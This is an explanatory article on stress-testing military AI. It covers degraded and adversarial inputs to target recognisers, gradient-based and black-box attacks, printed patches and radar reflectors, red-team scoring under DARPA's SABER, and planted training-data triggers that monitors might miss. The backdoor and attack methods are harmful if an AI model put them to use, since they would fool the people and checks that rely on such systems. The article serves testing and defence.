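# Stress-testing military AI with wrong and difficult inputs before deployment

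## What is tested, and why with wrong inputs

Stress-testing a military AI system means deliberately giving it wrong, degraded, hostile or unusually complex inputs before it enters service, to find where it fails. An ordinary acceptance test checks whether a system does its job in the conditions its specification describes. Testers run a stress test at the edges of those conditions and beyond them to learn what the system gets wrong, how often, and whether its operators would notice. The test article, meaning the exact version under test, can be a single trained model, a component that contains it, or a complete vehicle or command post with its crew.

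In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recogniser, software that picks out military objects in sensor data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, relayed by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), reports that the algorithm did well at first, when its data came from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and was used to search for one surface-to-surface missile. When it received data from another sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

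The 90 per cent in the headline was the confidence the algorithm assigned to its answers, including the wrong ones, not its measured accuracy. Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right, and here the two differed by about 65 percentage points. Simpson found this more worrying than the low accuracy, and he blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The case is thin evidence. Defense One does not give the number of images, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so its account does not show which change lowered the accuracy. Military Times has since described the 25 per cent as accuracy in "real conditions", which goes further than Defense One's account of a test with two sets of sensor data. Still, the second set was not faulty, and Defense One mentions no fog or enemy deception. The inputs were wrong only for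 that algorithm, because of what its training had left out. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom Defense One quotes, calls such algorithms brittle because they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. The missing images are harder to get than the extra pedestrian photographs that makers of driverless cars can take, because few people can photograph a Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missile from every side.

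### Recognisers, vehicles and planners

A target recogniser is the easiest of the military systems to test because each picture has a right answer. That answer serves as the test oracle, the standard testers use to judge whether an output is right.

An autonomous land, sea or air vehicle acts on what it senses, and each action changes what it senses next. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) attributes most of the difficulty of testing such systems to the absence of a human operator in continuous control. A human driver who sees ice slows down without a written requirement to do so. Without a driver, more of the responsibility for safety falls on the designer, the developer and the tester.

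Language models learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own. Staffs can use them to summarise intelligence or to propose targets and plans, and an agent, a language model with access to software tools, can carry out several such steps in a row. Testing them raises a different problem, because a plan can't be checked against a known correct answer. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH-2, an Air Force planning experiment, AI algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of the plans would have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also describes bad or nonsensical options among the proposals. An expert had to judge which plans were workable, which is slower and more open to dispute than labelling a photograph.

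### Why an acceptance test falls short

AI systems that learn from examples need new test methods because people did not write the rules they follow. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older, rule-based AI as "just software", which standard test methods cover. Developers of a learned system supply examples and a procedure for correcting errors. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a language model billions, and nobody can read them like a specification.

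There are also too many possible inputs for any test programme to cover. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists ten weather factors, from temperature to sun angle, as well as terrain, clutter, the enemy and friendly forces. It estimates that a system may meet billions to trillions of combinations. For example, ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, and a simulator that ran one every second would need more than 300 years to run them all.

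Engineers have long handled large input spaces by testing a well-chosen sample and interpolating between the results. This works when behaviour changes smoothly between the tested points. An aircraft's behaviour mostly does, and physics predicts where it may not, such as at speeds near Mach 1. The Department of Defense observes that for most learned models, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur. A small change of input can sharply change the output. Testers call such a place a performance boundary, and it need not lie at the edge of the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which a system should work. Unacceptable results can occur in scattered pockets inside the envelope, where evenly spaced test points miss them. Standard statistical designs therefore tend to overestimate how predictable a learned system is. This is a stronger reason to search deliberately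 for failures than the number of possible input combinations.

Testers therefore need to measure average and worst-case performance separately. A designed sample can estimate the average, but for the worst case the department recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary and use the result of each trial to choose the next one. A failure can still be hard to reproduce, because testers may be unable to recreate the exact input the model received, including details a person would never notice.

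A model can also fail because its training data doesn't match the conditions where it is used. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) give the example of a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain and then used in a jungle war. They argue that the military's usual measure of maturity, the Technology Readiness Level, does not capture this kind of gap. The scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system with a record in operations. A model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, because one demonstration tests it in only one set of conditions. The Simpson case is the kind of problem they describe. Browne and Bailey argue from examples and prior literature and report no experiment of their own.

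Training also involves chance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) points out that repeated runs on the same data can produce different models, so a test result for one model does not automatically apply to its successor. The manual also requires an independent test dataset that the developers never see. The dataset must resemble real operations, include examples unlike the training data, and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". The manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

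Testers should state in advance what a stress test covers. A careless test is open to the objection that a tester with enough freedom can make almost any model fail, and that a failure on an input no battlefield would produce is of little use to a commander. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a review of 74 studies with a survey of 128 practitioners, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) hold that a claim of robustness must name the thing under test, the behaviour it has to maintain, the threshold for passing, and the conditions. Evidence from one kind of change does not carry over to another, so a recogniser that keeps its accuracy under sensor noise still needs a separate test for fog.

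### Five kinds of input

Because evidence transfers so poorly, it helps to sort the inputs by what is the matter with them.

An invalid input, such as a waypoint at latitude 95 degrees or a message that stops halfway through, breaks the rules of the interface. Negative testing supplies invalid inputs, unexpected inputs and inputs that lie exactly on a limit. Fuzz testing generates such inputs at random and in bulk. The system should usually refuse an invalid input. For example, a vehicle should reject the waypoint, log the error and fall back on a safe behavior.

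Natural degradation is loss of quality that no enemy intended, from causes such as fog, sensor noise, missing data or a dirty lens. It can sharply reduce the accuracy of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent overall, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. An officer who knew only the overall figure would expect far too much of Maven in bad weather.

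An adversarial input is one designed to make the system produce a wrong output. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, reported the Pentagon's worry that an enemy might deceive a program into detecting targets that do not exist or ignoring ones that do. The means can be crude. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook mentions camouflage and stick-on panels that defeat an image recogniser but do not confuse human vision.

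Contradictory inputs can each look fine alone, but they cannot all be true. An autonomous vehicle may have to combine intelligence from before the mission with live radar, infrared and datalink reports. If the intelligence places an air-defence battery east of a river and the radar places it to the west, the vehicle could use the newer source, use the one with the higher stated confidence, or ask its operator. It could also average the two positions and plan around a battery in the middle of the river, where neither source places it. A language model that drafts a targeting summary from two incompatible reports must also handle the contradiction, and its fluent prose can hide how it resolved the conflict.

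The last category is inputs that are valid but unusually complex. Each item is accurate and legible, but there are more items than usual, they arrive in a rare combination, or the task changes halfway through. For example, a vehicle might have to track civilian traffic, friendly troops and two incoming threats while it receives new orders. Simpson's second dataset fits this category best, since it has several missiles instead of one and shows them from an unfamiliar view.

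These kinds of input are not always easy to tell apart. A blurred patch on a vehicle's roof could be mud or paint, and the pixels might be identical. The two differ in how often they occur and why. Fog occurs whether or not it would fool the system, so a tester can weight foggy pictures by how common fog is and get a meaningful average. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that works will use it again, so an average over random patterns is a poor guide to how the system will handle the enemy's best one. Owotogbe and colleagues treat adversarial and non-adversarial robustness as separate properties.

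### Developmental and operational tests, models and whole systems

The Pentagon divides official testing into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and its results go to them and to the programme's managers. Testers characterise performance and risk, look for defects, and can use artificial inputs that they vary one at a time. Operational testing puts the system into realistic mission conditions to determine whether it is effective and suitable in use. When testers assess how well training has prepared operators, the Pentagon wants ordinary service members at the controls and rules out engineers, contractors and "golden" crews.

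This division is less clear for learned systems. The department's AI guidebook calls for realistic conditions early in development, when a weakness is still cheap to fix, and for further measurement after fielding, because performance can drift as inputs change.

At both stages, testers can test the model alone or the whole system. A model test is quick and repeatable, and can run through thousands of pictures overnight. But engineers may compress a model to fit a smaller computer, which can alter its behaviour, and components that work separately can malfunction when combined. In its manual, the Department of Defense allows for tests of the model alone and requires tests of the model together with the rest of the system and its human team.

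A case in the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook shows what a model test would miss. Experts examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after its mandatory safety reviews and before it flew. They used a hazard analysis that traces commands and feedback through the whole system, including the people in it. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For instance, some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, which no number of test images would have revealed.

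Operators also matter because they can overrule the model. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final strike decision to a human, who can catch a wrong label before it does harm or ignore a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, makes operators less likely to reject wrong outputs, and a recogniser that assigns 90 per cent confidence to its mistakes makes this worse. A mission's failure rate can therefore be higher or lower than the model's.

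### Failure rate, error margin, reliability margin

The failure rate is the share of cases, under stated conditions, in which the output is unacceptable. Someone has to decide what is unacceptable, and a missed launcher and a false alarm over a school bus may deserve separate counts. The rate applies only to the stated conditions. Simpson's recogniser failed about three times in four on the second sensor's data, but to work out its failure rate for a campaign, one would also need to know how often such data would come in.

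The error margin expresses, as an interval or a bound, the statistical uncertainty that comes from measuring a rate on a limited number of cases. Five right answers out of twenty pictures and five hundred out of two thousand both come to 25 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the first result is compatible with a true accuracy from about a tenth to about a half, while the second is compatible only with values within roughly two points of 25 per cent. More pictures narrow the interval, but they do not correct for testing on the wrong kind of picture, so an accuracy figure measured in clear weather applies only to clear weather, however precise it is.

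A more practical measure is the reliability margin, which is how much worse than expected conditions can get before performance drops below the requirement. If planners expect visibility to fall to one kilometre, and the recogniser still meets its requirement at 600 metres, it has a margin of 400 metres. Officials deciding whether to field the system can consider this margin alongside the failure rate in an assurance case, a structured argument from test evidence that the system is fit for a stated use. Calculating the margin this way relies on performance declining steadily as the fog thickens. This assumption needs checking for a brittle model, which may pass at 800 metres and again at 600 but fail at 700.

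## Degraded and deceptive inputs to target recognition

To learn how snow affects a target recogniser, testers want pictures of the same targets in light, moderate and heavy snow. Test ranges can seldom supply these on demand, so testers take clean, labelled pictures and degrade them by computer in steps. Because the targets stay the same, any loss of accuracy from one step to the next comes from the degradation.

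The Pentagon's tools for this work are part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a software programme that runs from fiscal 2023 to 2029, according to Checkmaite, an application that combines the tools. JATIC belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (Soldier Systems, 2026). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) limits JATIC to tests of the model, not the whole system, starting with software that classifies images or finds objects in them, because such tools can serve many missions.

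### A graded series of degraded images

Checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial* demonstrates the procedure with JATIC's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK). The tester picks a model, a set of drone pictures, a score and one kind of degradation, here blur. The blur filter replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it, and the square grows in five steps from one pixel wide, which changes nothing, to nine. The software reruns the detector on every picture at every step and plots the score against the width of the blur, alongside a pass mark the tester sets. The tutorial uses only a handful of pictures and an arbitrary pass mark, so its curve illustrates the method but is not evidence about the detector.

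A nine-pixel blur means little to a commander, so the horizontal axis should carry a physical quantity where possible. For haze, the standard formula is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the colour the camera would record in clear air, A is the colour of the sky, d is the distance to the object and β is the thickness of the haze. If β is 1 per kilometre, 37 per cent of the light from a launcher one kilometre away reaches the camera, and 14 per cent from one two kilometres away. A realistic filter therefore needs the distance for each pixel. The toolkit uses a depth map and an estimate of the sky's colour, and NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* states that it does not attempt full atmospheric physics. The module treats light snow as another loss of visibility, but a haze filter does not reproduce snow that lies on a launcher and hides its outline.

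The order in which a tester applies simulated degradations also matters. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* separates changes to the scene before the sensor captures it, effects inside the sensor such as noise and blur, and later effects such as compression. A tester who compresses an image before adding sensor noise produces an image no camera would send. The tester can simulate a lost channel, such as a failed thermal camera, by filling it with zeros or repeating its last good frame. These are worth testing separately because the repeated frame still looks like valid data.

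Filtering an existing image cannot show the target from a new sensor angle. A photograph taken from the side does not show the vehicle's roof, so the tester needs a three-dimensional model of the target or another flight. Testing new angles matters because a change of angle was one of the differences that may have caused the Air Force recogniser to fail in Major General Simpson's account.

Suppose a system for recognising launchers must be 80 per cent accurate, and it scores 92, 90, 88, 61 and 58 per cent at five increasing levels of haze. Its average of 78 per cent looks like a near miss, but the individual scores show that it meets the requirement at the first three levels and falls well short at the last two. The performance boundary lies between the third and fourth levels, so the tester should add more levels there. It also helps to show the worst pictures to trained analysts. If they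 can't find the launcher either, a better model may not help, and the sensor or the mission plan has to change.

The Project Maven figures from 2024 provide a few points from such a comparison, for the software of that time. The overall accuracy of about 60 per cent also depends on how much bad weather was in the sample. If a fifth of the pictures had bad weather and Maven scored 30 per cent on those, it must have scored about 68 per cent on the rest. We would need the human analysts' score on the same bad-weather pictures to separate the weakness of the algorithm from the difficulty of the pictures. Newer military results exist, but not all are public. Kitware, which develops NRTK, presented the toolkit's results on operational data at a naval workshop in March 2026. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) lists the talk, on detectors of objects at sea, under a restricted session.

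Bad conditions also tend to occur together. Testing every combination of three kinds of degradation at five levels each takes 125 passes through the whole dataset. With six kinds at five levels, a tester has 405 single and paired conditions to run, but 11,875 combinations of three or four. *TestifAI* (2026) reduces this work by training a second model on the results for singles and pairs to predict the rest. On five vision and language benchmarks, the predictions for three and four simultaneous degradations had an aggregate error below 7 per cent. That is accurate enough to decide where to test next, but it is weaker support for approving a system, because a small aggregate error can hide one combination on which the prediction is badly wrong.

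NRTK's *Validation and Trust* calls the toolkit's results "indicative rather than authoritative". By February 2026, the toolkit's developers at Kitware had verified that the code was correct and repeatable, but they were still collecting real degraded images to compare with the simulated ones. They advise against using the toolkit for certification or for precise predictions of performance in the field. The defaults assume ordinary colour pictures, and applying blur and then noise may not match what happens when both occur at once. A simulated series is therefore best used to rank models and identify which conditions deserve an expensive field trial.

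Some degradation is so gradual that testers may not think to simulate it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, mentions dirt that builds up on a sensor, slow changes in a landscape, and updates to the sensor's software. These updates can alter a recogniser's inputs even when the recogniser itself is unchanged.

### The worst small change

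Fog falls on every pixel alike, whereas an enemy can choose which pixels to change. Testers write this as an optimisation problem. Let x be a picture, y its correct label and f the recogniser. The loss L is the number that training tries to make small, and it grows as the output moves away from the right answer. The attacker looks for a change δ that does the following:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

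The limit ε keeps the change small by capping either the change to any single pixel value or the total size of all the changes. If f still gives the right answer for the worst δ, the model is robust on that picture up to ε. A tester can raise ε in steps to get a curve of worst-case accuracy that corresponds to the one for haze.

Small changes to an image can cause large errors because their effects add up across many pixels. Consider a simple model that multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values in a 32-by-32 colour picture by a weight of plus or minus 0.1 and adds up the results. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 0.06. An attacker who matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight shifts the total by 3.07, about 55 times as much. A good score under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a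 model will withstand an attack. For a real network, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in that direction, and stronger attacks take many small steps.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small network to sort everyday pictures into ten classes, with 73 per cent accuracy, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. To represent an attacker who did not have the model itself, they trained a substitute, used it to compute changes to the pictures, and tried those changes on the original model.

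| What the attacker has | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model, with its parameters | 8% |
| Its training data and its architecture | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy therefore preserved ten of the 65 percentage points of accuracy that the strongest attack removed. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised the defender's accuracy only from 18 to 20 per cent. The researchers caution that the dataset is very uniform, which may have made the substitute models unusually close to the original. Military sensor data could be harder to imitate, and the researchers recommend that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on its production models.

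The RAND team calls its weakest attacker "black-box", but the term often describes a tester with more access than that attacker had, one who can send inputs to the system and see its outputs. Such a tester can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. A single step takes more than 3,000 queries on a tiny picture and about three million on a one-megapixel colour image. Other methods need fewer queries but give less exact estimates.

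A tester with full access can compute the gradient directly, which makes it practical to estimate worst-case accuracy over thousands of pictures and many values of ε, and to look inside the network to see why an attack failed. Every attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might do more damage, and a query-only test usually gives a looser limit. If a contractor allows only queries, the tester may find no successful attack simply because the search was weak.

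### Defences and the attacks adapted to them

The same weakness has misled people who build defences. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, based its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) on the observation that existing defences protected against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019).

Suppose a developer adds a step g that smooths each picture before the recogniser sees it. The smoothing removes changes computed for the recogniser alone, so the defence looks excellent. An attacker who learns about the smoothing will instead look for changes that survive it, by maximising L(f(g(x + δ)), y). If g has no usable gradient, the attacker can replace it with a similar function that has one. If g contains random choices, the attacker can average over many of them. A test that omits attacks adapted to the defence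 measures only how well it works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that rely on keeping something from the attacker. Shuffling the pixels in a secret order made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent. They left open what happens once the attacker discovers the defence, so the result applies only while the order stays secret. They also divided the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. Each model had less data to learn from, and under the weakest attack its accuracy was 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data.

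GARD's lasting products are mostly test equipment. DARPA's *GARD* lists the Armory testbed, a library of attacks and defences called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a dataset of physical patches named APRICOT, and a set of "test dummies" from Google, each representing a common idea for a defence. The page gives no figure for how much any defence improved. Armory lets researchers vary a scenario to see whether a defence holds up, but DARPA (2021) describes it as a way to try defences against known attacks, so a defence that passes there still needs testing against an attack written specifically for it. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of its tools had gone to the CDAO. JATIC's 2024 list includes both Armory and the toolbox.

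### A certified bound and its limits

Since any attack can be followed by a better one, researchers have looked for guarantees that hold against every attack within a stated size. The best known is randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system classifies many copies of it, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, with p above one half. No change whose total size is smaller than

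R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the result. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the proof limits how many votes such a shift can change.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius R is about 0.32. In practice, testers have to estimate p. If 900 out of 1,000 noisy copies agree, a cautious tester uses the lower 95 per cent confidence bound, about 0.88, and certifies a radius of about 0.30. Each certificate therefore requires a thousand classifications. It covers only the system that votes over the noisy copies, not the underlying model used on its own. It guarantees that the answer will not change within the radius, but not that the answer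 is correct.

For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a certified radius of 0.32 covers a change of about one and a half brightness levels out of 255 in every value. A sticker of five by five pixels that changes each of its 75 values by 0.5 produces a change of size 4.3, more than thirteen times the radius, although it covers less than 3 per cent of the picture. A light haze that brightens every value by 0.1 produces a change of size 5.5. Turning the vehicle by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel along its edges. The certificate is useful against small digital tampering, but most changes an enemy can make with paint, netting or a new position are far larger than the certified radius.

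### Patches, reflectors and altered voices

An enemy usually can't edit the pixels inside an American drone, so a physical attack puts the pattern on or near the target, where it has to work at whatever distance and angle and in whatever light the drone sees it. The attacker therefore optimises the average loss over many simulated views and restricts the colours to those a printer can produce. Even so, a patch that is 80 pixels wide from 100 feet is only 20 pixels wide from 400 feet, and its fine detail is lost.

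The RAND team tested this by driving a Jeep through high desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the three detection models. Digitally inserted patches cut detection to almost nothing, but printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet, printed patches could cause a detector to identify the Jeep as two objects, and above that height they stopped working. The researchers estimate that at the altitudes and distances of real surveillance aircraft, a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field, which is too large for any moving target.

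The report adds that even if a patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, the vehicle would be detected once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. That figure is correct at 30 frames a second, but it assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, as the report acknowledges in a note. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle could go undetected for much longer than 3.3 seconds and then be detected for a while. Testers should measure the longest unbroken run of misses as well as the share of frames missed.

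Tests on radar images gave a similar result. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes and works at night and through vegetation. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal corner reflectors a foot wide, which show up as bright spots, and placed them on vehicles in radar images. The detector's mean average precision, a score that depends on both locating and labelling objects correctly, fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56 per cent, and the bright spots also show an analyst where to look.

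Simple changes to the audio reduced a voice-recognition system's accuracy more than an optimised attack did. The system, which identified Mandarin speakers from intercepted speech, was right 82 per cent of the time. An optimised attack, inaudible to people, reduced this to 70 per cent, while added static reduced it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. Even a 10 per cent cut in the sampling rate, which listeners don't notice, caused a significant loss. The comparison is a little unfair to the optimised attack, because its designers had aimed it at software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. Testers should still treat ordinary degradation as a method an enemy could use, and it may be the easiest one.

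Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies. They recommend combining several sensors, since a printed patch does not fool a radar. They also warn that it matters how the sensors are combined, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder), and two of the three failed to detect the woman correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. A stress test of combined sensors should therefore include cases in which two sensors fail together or the classification keeps changing.

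### Time, motive and decoys

The RAND findings on patches apply mainly to surveillance from a distance, the use the study focused on. The patches failed because of altitude, but they did have an effect below 100 feet, where a small attack drone may spend the end of its flight. The study did not cover digital tampering or decoys.

David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in IEEE Spectrum that civilian systems may be fairly safe because an attack takes effort, but that military systems are not, because the enemy has "the time, energy, and ability" to make one. Armed forces most want to send machines into places the enemy controls, where the enemy can also alter the surroundings. Danks offers no measurements, and a small patch is still hard to see from 25,000 feet, however motivated the enemy is. Still, that motivation makes it unwise to treat today's difficulties as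 permanent. The RAND team found that attacks on speech systems were improving quickly and already worked over the air in quiet rooms.

Danks's remedy is to keep people involved, since no analyst would mistake a turtle for a rifle. He acknowledges that this has limits, because intelligence sensors collect more than people can look at, and some process data on board and may not keep the original image. In the RAND scenario, people check only the objects that the software reports, so they never see a launcher that it misses. An attack that hides something is therefore slow to be discovered, although retraining against that particular pattern is often easy once someone has noticed it. An exercise can measure how many days pass before anyone notices.

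Decoys, by contrast, give the reviewers too much to do. If an analyst needs two minutes for each reported launcher, 300 inflatable ones take ten hours to review. A test with decoys should therefore count false alarms per hour and measure the delay before analysts reach a real target, since a recogniser can find every real launcher but report so many decoys that analysts reach the real ones late. Zhang and colleagues point out one drawback for the side that uses decoys, which is that each one the defender recognises becomes a training example.

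### Red teams against complete vehicles

According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested these attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and the operational risks "remain largely unknown". The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to assess these risks by attacking real autonomous vehicles in realistic settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes it as a 24-month effort.

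The first exercise pits a red team against a ground vehicle that has to cross difficult terrain, and the second against a small helicopter-like drone on reconnaissance and strike missions. The red team may combine physical objects, adversarial patterns, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. It could jam the drone operator's control link and then deceive the software that takes over, which would remove the human check that Danks relies on. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will receive different amounts of information about the system, to test how much access helps an attacker, and must consider effects on several sensors. That would extend RAND's comparison from small images to whole vehicles.

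The programme manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, proposes to score the red team by

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights θ add up to one. If an attack halves the ground vehicle's average speed, P is 0.5. With T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and equal weights, R comes to 2.5. The formula needs care, however. An attack that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect at all would score 3. For the drone, Bastian's slides put the mission failure rate in the numerator of P, so that a more successful attack would lower the score, and the formula makes sense only with the success rate under attack in that place. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes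 four experiments, with targets of 10, 20 and 40 per cent above the first experiment's score.

Those percentages are goals. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, but reported no findings. Until results are published, the RAND trial with one Jeep remains a large part of the public evidence on how military recognition software performs against printed patches outdoors.

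### Triggers planted in the training data

The attacks described so far alter the inputs to a trained model, but an enemy who can reach the training data can alter the model itself. Suppose someone adds correctly labelled pictures of civilian lorries to a public dataset, and each lorry has a small yellow triangle on its door. If the triangle predicts the label more reliably than the vehicle's shape does, a model trained on the dataset may learn to rely on it. Years later, the model could then classify a missile launcher with the same triangle as a civilian lorry. The National Academies call such backdoor attacks "particularly insidious", because the labels are correct and checking them will reveal nothing wrong.

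Testing on clean data does not reveal the trigger because the model behaves normally whenever the triangle is absent, and no picture in the test set contains it. Adding more clean pictures, or blurred or hazy ones, does not help. The National Academies judge it intractable to test every possible trigger. Even a black-and-white pattern of four by four pixels has 65,536 versions, each of which could sit at thousands of positions in a picture, and real triggers can be larger, coloured or almost invisible.

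They recommend protecting the training data and adding a monitor that watches for a drop in the model's performance during operation. Testers cannot find the trigger, but they can check the monitor by planting their own backdoor, activating it, and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm. This works for attacks that degrade performance broadly. A monitor that tracks average performance could miss a trigger that hides one type of launcher on one day, because the average would barely change.

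## Invalid inputs and automated search for the conditions that cause failure

A position report that arrives twice, or a distance reading that contains no number, may be enough by itself to make an autonomous vehicle fail. Testers use negative testing to find such failures. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense treats negative testing as part of failure-path testing, in which testers trace the events that lead from a fault to an unwanted outcome. It lists faults such as slow or failed networks, exhausted memory, lost database connections, numbers too large for their storage, and two processes that change the same data at once.

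### Malformed messages, impossible values and lost links

Impossible values do the most harm when the software accepts them without an error. Suppose a vehicle has the rule "stop if the distance ahead is below 50 metres". Software often records a failed reading as a special value called "not a number". Under the usual arithmetic standard, testing whether that value is below 50 gives false, so the vehicle drives on. If the programmer instead writes "continue only if the distance is at least 50 metres", the same faulty value stops the vehicle.

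Errors are also common at the limits of a range. A signed 16-bit number can go up to 32,767, and adding one turns it into −32,768. An aircraft that stores its altitude in feet this way could appear to be far below sea level after climbing past 32,767 feet. A tester who tries 32,766, 32,767 and 32,768 will find this error at once, while one who tries random altitudes up to 40,000 feet may not learn which value caused it.

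If a vehicle is set to return home after ten seconds without contact, testers cut its radio link for slightly less than ten seconds, exactly ten, and slightly more. They also need to test what happens when the link is restored, because the radio may then deliver queued orders that the vehicle should no longer obey.

An underwater vehicle estimates its position from its own movements and surfaces for a satellite fix to correct the estimate, but the two readings can conflict. If the fix is 400 metres from an estimate that should have drifted by at most 50 metres, one of them is wrong. The software has to compare them before it can reject either, so the tester needs to supply both at once.

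Testers use fuzzing because nobody can think of every bad message. A simple fuzzer takes recorded messages, flips bits, cuts fields short or repeats them, and logs any crash, freeze or dangerous command that follows. If each message carries a 32-bit checksum, a number computed from the contents to detect damage, a randomly altered message passes the check only about once in 4.3 billion tries. The fuzzer therefore has to recompute the checksum after each change so that the corrupted contents reach the code that processes them.

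Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each message triggers, and keep the messages that reach new parts. This works well for hand-written message handlers and route planners. A neural network performs nearly the same arithmetic for every picture, so the record reveals little about it, and fuzzing mainly tests the software around the model.

### What a safe response looks like

In its guidebook, the Pentagon asks testers to check the error message, the log entry, the recovery (such as a retry or a fallback) and graceful degradation, in which the system drops some functions and keeps the rest. For example, a ground vehicle that loses its radar could alert its operator and continue at walking pace using its cameras, then stop if the cameras also fail.

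No single response to a fault is safe in every situation. Stopping protects a lorry on an empty track, but in a convoy under fire it blocks the other vehicles. An aircraft cannot stop, and an underwater vehicle that surfaces when its navigation fails may give away its position. Testers therefore need to repeat the same fault in different phases of the mission. They should also count the alerts, because a sensor that fails ten times a second can produce 600 warnings a minute.

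Some systems use a runtime assurance monitor as the fallback. This is a program with fixed rules that surrounds the autonomy software and can take control from it. The Department of Defense relaxes its evidence requirements for the autonomy software when a validated monitor is on board, so the monitor itself needs thorough testing. Testers send it dangerous commands to see whether it intervenes in time, and safe ones to see how often it intervenes unnecessarily. If a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second needs 30 metres to stop, every half-second of delay in the monitor adds five metres to that distance. A monitor that reads the same faulty sensor as the autonomy software will miss the same obstacle. The department also concedes that it is hard to define the boundary of safe behaviour in many dimensions and check it in real time.

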